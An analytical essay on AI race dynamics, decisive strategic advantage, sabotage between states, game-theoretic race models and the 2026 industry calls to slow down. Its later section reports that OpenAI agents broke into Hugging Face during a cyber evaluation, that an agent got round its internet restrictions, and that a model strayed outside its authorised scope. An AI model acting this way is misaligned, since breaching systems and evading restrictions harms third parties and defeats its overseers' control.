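An opinion column, Mint's *Data-centre slowdown*, argues that the first lab with fully self-improving AI might gain only a month or two before others followed or leapfrogged it. The columnist thinks it implausible that any winner will dominate forever unless it literally disables or destroys its competitors. The argument about decisive strategic advantage centres on that exception, in which a lab could disable its competitors and so would not need to win their customers.

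In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that the front-runner's chances of dominance depend on the size of its lead relative to the length of the takeoff, the rise from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second begins. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it together, and none will be far enough ahead to overpower the rest. If it lasts months or a few years, either result is possible.

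Suppose the second lab starts its takeoff three months after the first. If a takeoff takes two weeks, the leader will have had superintelligence for ten or eleven weeks when the second lab starts. If it takes five years, the leader will be only 5% of the way through. Leads of a few weeks or months, like those between OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, would be decisive only if the takeoff were very fast or the leader could slow its rivals down.

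Even after a completed takeoff, the leader would need the means to act, such as weapons, factories or control of other people's computers. RAND cites construction times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for chip plants and 1.25 to 5.5 years for data centres. Advanced AI would no doubt speed up construction, but even the quickest chip plant would have to be built ten times faster to be finished within a three-month lead. The lab would also need land, electricity and permits, none of which a cyberattack requires.

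### The American atomic monopoly

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted 49 months, much longer than any lab has led on the ECI. Although the bomb had just destroyed two cities, Stalin still consolidated his control of Eastern Europe during those years. In June 1948 he blockaded West Berlin, and the Americans responded with an airlift.

One reason is that turning a bomb design into an arsenal took years. The United States needed reactors and enrichment plants to make the material, aircraft to carry the weapons and crews trained to assemble them. It had about nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948, and by the time the stockpile reached the hundreds, the monopoly had ended. Spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had also shortened the monopoly by passing on an American design that the first Soviet bomb closely followed.

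AI differs from the atomic bomb in some ways that favour a runaway leader. An AI system might design its successor, which a bomb could not do. Copying software is also much quicker than producing plutonium, so a lab with spare chips could run thousands of copies of a new model within hours. But the United States was a victorious superpower with the world's largest economy, whereas a lab is subject to the laws of the country where its computers are located.

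### What governments can do to a leading lab

The American government has already put pressure on a leading lab. In early 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The designation threatened Anthropic's own military contracts and gave other defence contractors a reason to avoid Claude. Anthropic did not have the power to override the designation, so it challenged it in court.

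The designation did not cripple Anthropic, whose revenue kept growing quickly, but governments have stronger tools. Suspending a model, as happened with Claude Fable 5 in 2026, can deprive a lab of sales to all its customers at once. Sales pay for the next generation of chips, so a long suspension would interrupt RAND's reinvestment loop. It would do less to stop self-improvement if the lab could still use the model for its own research. To stop a runaway lead, a government would have to control what the lab does inside its own data centres or cut off their electricity.

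A majority of Anthropic's seven co-founders will direct a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on key matters, including the election of some directors. This arrangement is meant to protect the company's mission from investor pressure. If Anthropic became dominant, however, outside shareholders could not outvote the founders on those matters, so any restraint would have to come from the founders themselves, the courts or the government.

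A government may be reluctant to use its powers against a lab that it depends on. If Furman is right that second-best AI may fail in cybersecurity and espionage, a government whose military relies on one lab's system cannot easily punish that lab without weakening its military. The lab would have influence because it is hard to replace. Several suppliers of similar quality would reduce that influence, so a close race between labs also strengthens the government's position.

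This assumes that officials notice the danger and act in time. Drafting an order and defending it in court can take months, and a lab might not disclose what its best system can do. A government would have many chances to intervene if the lead developed over several years, but might have none if it developed within weeks.

### Sabotage by rival states

Foreign governments can also interfere. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that any major power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let that rival gain permanent dominance. They described escalating measures, from spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs to physical attacks on data centres. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold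 War's mutual assured destruction, and thought it already described the major powers' position.

If they are right, the more decisive a lab's lead looks, the more it invites attack. Sabotage would be especially effective in a close race, where a four-month delay would turn a three-month lead into a one-month lag. If the leader already had a runaway lead, the same delay might come too late.

Critics, including the forecaster Peter Wildeford, doubt that the threat would work as well as nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but no obvious moment marks when an AI project becomes a bid for domination. Much of the progress also consists of ideas and software that satellites cannot detect. A state might therefore strike too late or attack a harmless project.

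A calculation with invented numbers shows how serious the second error could be. Suppose that 5% of large training runs would give their owner a decisive advantage. A rival's spies raise the alarm for 90% of these runs, but also for 10% of the others. The chance that an alarm is correct is then

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 32%

About two in three attacks would hit an ordinary project, and each could start a war. A government that understood this might hesitate to attack, which would make its threat less credible.

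Sabotage may also fail to do lasting damage. A lab can keep copies of its model in several places and spread its training across many data centres. Its researchers will still remember their methods after an attack. Defenders can also move computers underground or threaten to retaliate. The attacker might gain only a few months, although that could be enough to catch up if its own project was close behind.

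These objections make sabotage an unreliable way to preserve a balance between states, but a lab would still be vulnerable to it. A private company cannot shoot down missiles, and it would struggle to keep out a determined foreign intelligence service. It would need its own government's protection, and in return the government could demand a say in how the company used its AI.

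## How expecting a single winner changes the race

A lab that expects the winner to take everything will spend more and take more risks to be first, even if that expectation is wrong. Suppose two labs are level, and one is considering an extra month of safety tests that would cut its chance of finishing first from 50% to 40%. Its managers have to decide long before anyone learns how much more first place is worth than second. If they think the difference is $1 trillion, the month costs them $100 billion in expected winnings, compared with $5 billion if they think it is $50 billion.

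### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race in which n teams try to build the first powerful AI. Chance gives each team a capability c between 0 and μ (mu), with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses its safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest

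score = c − s

The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, but considers losing as bad as a disaster if e is 1, which is roughly the view of someone who thinks the winner takes everything.

In an example with two teams, μ and e both equal 1, and neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety level, s, by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by one point. This adds s × 1% to its expected utility, because winning has value only if the AI works. But the team already had a 50% chance of winning, and in those cases a disaster is now one point more likely, which subtracts 0.5%. The gain and loss are equal when s is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%.

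The table applies the paper's formulas to other cases, all with μ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The risk is higher with five teams than with two in every column. Halving the enmity reduces the risk in every case, and eliminates it when there are two ignorant teams.

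Knowledge of rivals' progress makes things worse than complete ignorance. When everyone knows all the capabilities, the strongest team always wins, but it takes only as many precautions as its lead allows:

safety = lead over the second team ÷ e

The winner's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. A lead of 0.3 gives 30% safety if e is 1 and 60% if e is 0.5. With no lead, the winner takes no precautions. In this model, a close race between labs that each believe in a single winner is therefore the most dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic were level on the ECI in November 2026.

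The teams choose only once, though, and cannot respond to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes more likely as the leading firm's AI gets further ahead of safety research. The race has no finish line, and each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

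The firms race when the risk is low, but when it is high, racing at full speed is no longer stable, and they can hold back without a government telling them to. At intermediate levels, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model because a firm that hides its progress can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. So whether labs should publish figures on their unreleased models, as OpenAI has proposed, depends partly on whether they can still respond to what they learn.

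### Racing towards a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race in which each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Putting resources into speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting them into safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms leads them to put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

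In the model, a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI if the number of firms is below a critical market size. Above that size, it expects to lose by achieving AGI but races anyway. Invented numbers can help explain why. Suppose the winner gains 100 from AGI, the loser gains nothing, and each loses 150 in a disaster.

| | Few firms | Many firms |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster | 20% | 50% |
| Expected value if the firm wins | 50 | −25 |
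| Expected value if a rival wins | −30 | −75 |

In the crowded race, every firm would be better off if nobody built AGI. But if somebody is going to build it, a firm would rather lose 25 than 75. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her university's public policy school, that a catastrophe would hit firms whether or not they were in the market, so they may as well take part and hope to win.

Mergers can help by reducing the pressure on firms to hurry. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but in a market below the critical size it can also make AGI safer, because firms put some of the extra resources into precautions. If one firm convincingly promises to move more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. None of these measures helps in every version of the model.

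The table also shows why a worse disaster need not deter anyone. A firm suffers the disaster whoever causes it, so if the risk is the same either way, the loss drops out of the comparison:

gain from being first = (1 − chance of disaster) × (value of first place − value of second place)

Tan (2025) builds a model on this cancellation in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Suppose that deploying AGI costs 10, that it has an 80% chance of being safe, and that a disaster costs each side 100. A lab that deploys then breaks even on average if AGI is worth 37.5 ((10 + 0.2 × 100) ÷ 0.8). But if second place is worthless, competition pushes the lab to deploy once AGI is worth 12.5 (10 ÷ 0.8). Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". Tripling the cost of a disaster raises the break-even value to 87.5 but leaves the 12.5 unchanged.

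Fear of an AI disaster can even make a lab move faster. A lab might think its own AI has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's only 80%. If it counts a disaster as a loss of 100, going first gains it an extra 10 (10% × 100), and the worse the disaster it fears, the larger that gain. Tan calls this the "saviour premium".

The cancellation works only if waiting does not reduce the risk. If a lab's delay led its rival to wait too, both would have more time for safety research, and the size of the disaster would matter again. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and the rival will not stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other, which is largely why high risk restrains them.

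### If second place pays too

These models make different assumptions about the prize. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume firms see enormous value in being first, according to UChicago Harris. Tan treats second place as worth about nothing, while Armstrong and colleagues leave the value of second place open. Sharing the prize shrinks Tan's suicide region. In the example above, the region disappears if the follower receives 40% of AGI's value, because competition then triggers deployment only at 62.5, the break-even value. A windfall clause large enough to share the gains between labs could have this effect.

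But labs may race hard even if coming second is lucrative. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three equal labs during a takeoff, the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The winner's prize is half of the industry's eventual value, and the labs share the other half equally. A lab with a year's lead over two evenly matched rivals would have only a 55% chance of winning the prize. The labs in the model still put half of their computing power into capabilities research.

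| Three labs | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, when a head start counts half as much | 29 months | 49% |
| Deciding separately, when speed doesn't affect the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| Following one common rule | 69 months | 6% |

By Gan's equations, halving the contested part of the industry's value would also give the figures in the second row.

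Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, then set the importance of a head start so that the labs in the model would choose that speed. These figures are not forecasts, and the model can't confirm that competition for a prize is what drives real labs. It does show that, on these assumptions, impatience and disregard for harm to others would not be enough to make labs go so fast.

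The share of the added risk that comes from the prize also depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If each lab must first count all the harm that its own research adds, removing the contest closes only the remaining 39%. The order matters because the two causes reinforce each other. A lab that ignores most of the risk has less reason to hold back from racing for the prize.

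Gan also finds that labs would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their capability findings immediately, because none could get ahead. Real labs publish late and keep much of their work private, but the result still implies that the faster ideas spread through the catch-up channels between labs, the less a lab gains by hurrying to find them.

### Does talk of a race create one?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of an AI race could do harm even if nobody was racing. It makes rivals feel insecure, discourages the cooperation that safety needs, and may start a real race. Winning would also be dangerous, since others might fight to prevent it and the winner would hold a great deal of power. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence that the Chinese government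 was trying to reach superintelligence before the United States. If American leaders act on the mistaken belief that it is, China may start such a programme in response.

Young (2025) makes the related argument in *Who's Driving?* that who controls AGI may matter less than how people handle the fight for control. Changing what counts as success could also weaken the framing. In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), Nick Reese, a former Department of Homeland Security official, suggested that people might judge AI as they judge airlines, by whether flights run on time and avoid crashes.

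Defenders of racing reply that superintelligence would let its owner dominate everyone else and that rivals will build it regardless, so stopping alone would achieve little and let someone worse get it first. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who in 2024 called hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful".

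This reply depends on what rivals would do if a lab stopped. Suppose that two equal labs can either race or hold back. If both hold back, they avoid a disaster and split a prize of 100. If either or both race, there is a chance p of a disaster that costs each of them 100. A lab that races alone takes the whole prize if all goes well, so it gains by breaking the truce only when

100 × (1 − p) − 100 × p > 50

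which requires p to be below 25%. At those low risks the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. Above 25%, each lab prefers to hold back as long as it trusts the other to do the same. If the other races, it still does better to race too.

An even smaller risk would be enough to sustain a truce if second place were valuable. If a lone racer got 70 and the other lab 30, a lab would gain by breaking the truce only if p was below about 12%. Belief in a single winner therefore makes a truce harder to sustain, because it raises the reward for breaking the truce and makes each lab expect the other to break it.

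### Making one leader on purpose

Another response is to merge Western AGI development into a single project, an option that Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers. With fewer Western competitors there would be less reason to rush, though teams inside the project might still compete. The project could also combine the labs' computing power to get further ahead of China, then use the extra lead to slow down when the work became most dangerous.

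But China might merge its own projects and try harder to steal American models. A large American project could also be slow and bureaucratic. And if its backers had justified it as a way to beat China, they would find it politically hard to pause, however large the lead. The formula from *Racing to the Precipice*, with invented inputs, can illustrate how a merger might raise or lower safety. If a merger raises the leader's advantage from 0.3 to 0.4 and enmity stays at 0.5, safety rises from 60% to 80%. If the same merger alarms the other side so much that enmity rises to 1 on both sides, safety falls to 40%.

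Forethought also sees benefits in competition that a merger would destroy. Competing labs examine one another's systems and publish safety research to look responsible, and they give customers better access to AI. A single project tied closely to the American government would concentrate power and make a coup easier. For this reason, Forethought tentatively concludes that centralising would probably do more harm than good, but it calls the question very unclear.

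It proposes limiting the leader's advantage instead. One way would be to make the leading project sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used to train its best model. Rivals could then never fall too far behind to catch up, which would also make first place less valuable.

OpenAI's 2018 charter includes a voluntary commitment to back a single leader. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, the company promises to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The charter suggests that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

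A credible promise of this kind would remove a close rival at the most dangerous moment. But OpenAI decides for itself which projects are value-aligned and how close they are, so rivals can't count on it to stop competing. The clause would be especially hard to apply in a close race. If OpenAI thought Anthropic had an even chance of success within two years, it would probably think much the same of itself. It would also have to tell the investors paying for its data centres that it was giving their advantage to a competitor.

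### Calls to slow down in 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published in late July and signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. It says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. As Fortune (2026) noted, the signatories wanted the ability to slow down if necessary. They did not call for an immediate pause. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

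OpenAI also had more immediate reasons to slow down. In July its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. On 18 August the company said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. By then Siegler was comparing the frontier to a motor race under a caution flag, but he noted that the labs had no formal agreement to slow down. In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got round its internet restrictions. It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

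On 12 September Amodei published the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Within nine hours the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan expects it would not slow a race, because each lab would gain as much from hurrying as before. Even if every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe in the model would fall only from 75% to about 54%, because the labs would use all their remaining computing power to race.

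Since October the proposals have become more specific, but the labs have kept releasing models. In November OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki suggested that labs agree not to train models past a set perplexity score until they can monitor them well enough. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) notes that he did not say what the first limit should be and that no lab is bound by such a limit.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. Work on its next flagship model would start in January instead of November. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from capabilities to safety, security and compliance, and more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller-scale research continued, so the delay will set Anthropic's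 progress back by less than six weeks.

Hours later, Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's proposed rules as "regulatory capture", because large labs could afford to follow them more easily than small companies. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) observed that eleven weeks of such appeals had produced no new laws by early December.

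### What a pause reveals

A lab that didn't believe in a single winner could slow down without worrying much about its rivals. Labs have seldom done this. They mostly ask for rules that bind everyone, and the employees' statement gives competition as the reason. This doesn't prove they expect one lab to take everything. In Gan's model, labs race when second place is valuable, and a public company may worry about losing next year's customers without worrying about AGI at all.

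A lab could accept delays this short while believing that the prize is large but that a few weeks won't decide who gets it. At the ECI's usual pace of 15 points a year, six weeks of progress is about 1.7 points, roughly the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic in September. Anthropic was therefore willing to risk a lead of typical size, though not a large one. If it had thought the next six weeks would settle the race, it would have needed a very strong reason to wait.

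Fear of accidents best explains OpenAI's pauses, because they followed incidents or worrying tests, but that fear is hard to separate from outside pressure. An agent that breaks into another company's computers can bring lawsuits and investigations as well as a disaster. OpenAI told reporters in September that it was putting off its stock-market listing until at least the next year while it worked on safety. Amodei says that no incident caused Anthropic's delay. According to Ya Libnan, though, many employees at both companies believe that their most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and some want to stop training new ones. A lab that ignored these employees could lose staff to its rivals.

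A lab's call for regulation is weak evidence of either selflessness or greed. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a purely self-interested firm may want common rules because they free it from having to match its rivals' shortcuts. The same rules could keep small competitors out, as Sacks suspects, and a lab could support them for both reasons.

A pause may even be a sign that a lab is confident in its lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader sometimes stops and waits for safety research while its follower keeps going, because its lead is large enough to allow it. A lab that believes its unreleased models are well ahead could do the same, and the public would see only that it had slowed down. Anthropic has said that it will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by January. If it kept waiting while a rival moved clearly ahead, it would be giving up much more,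 and that would be much better evidence that it cares more about safety than about being first.
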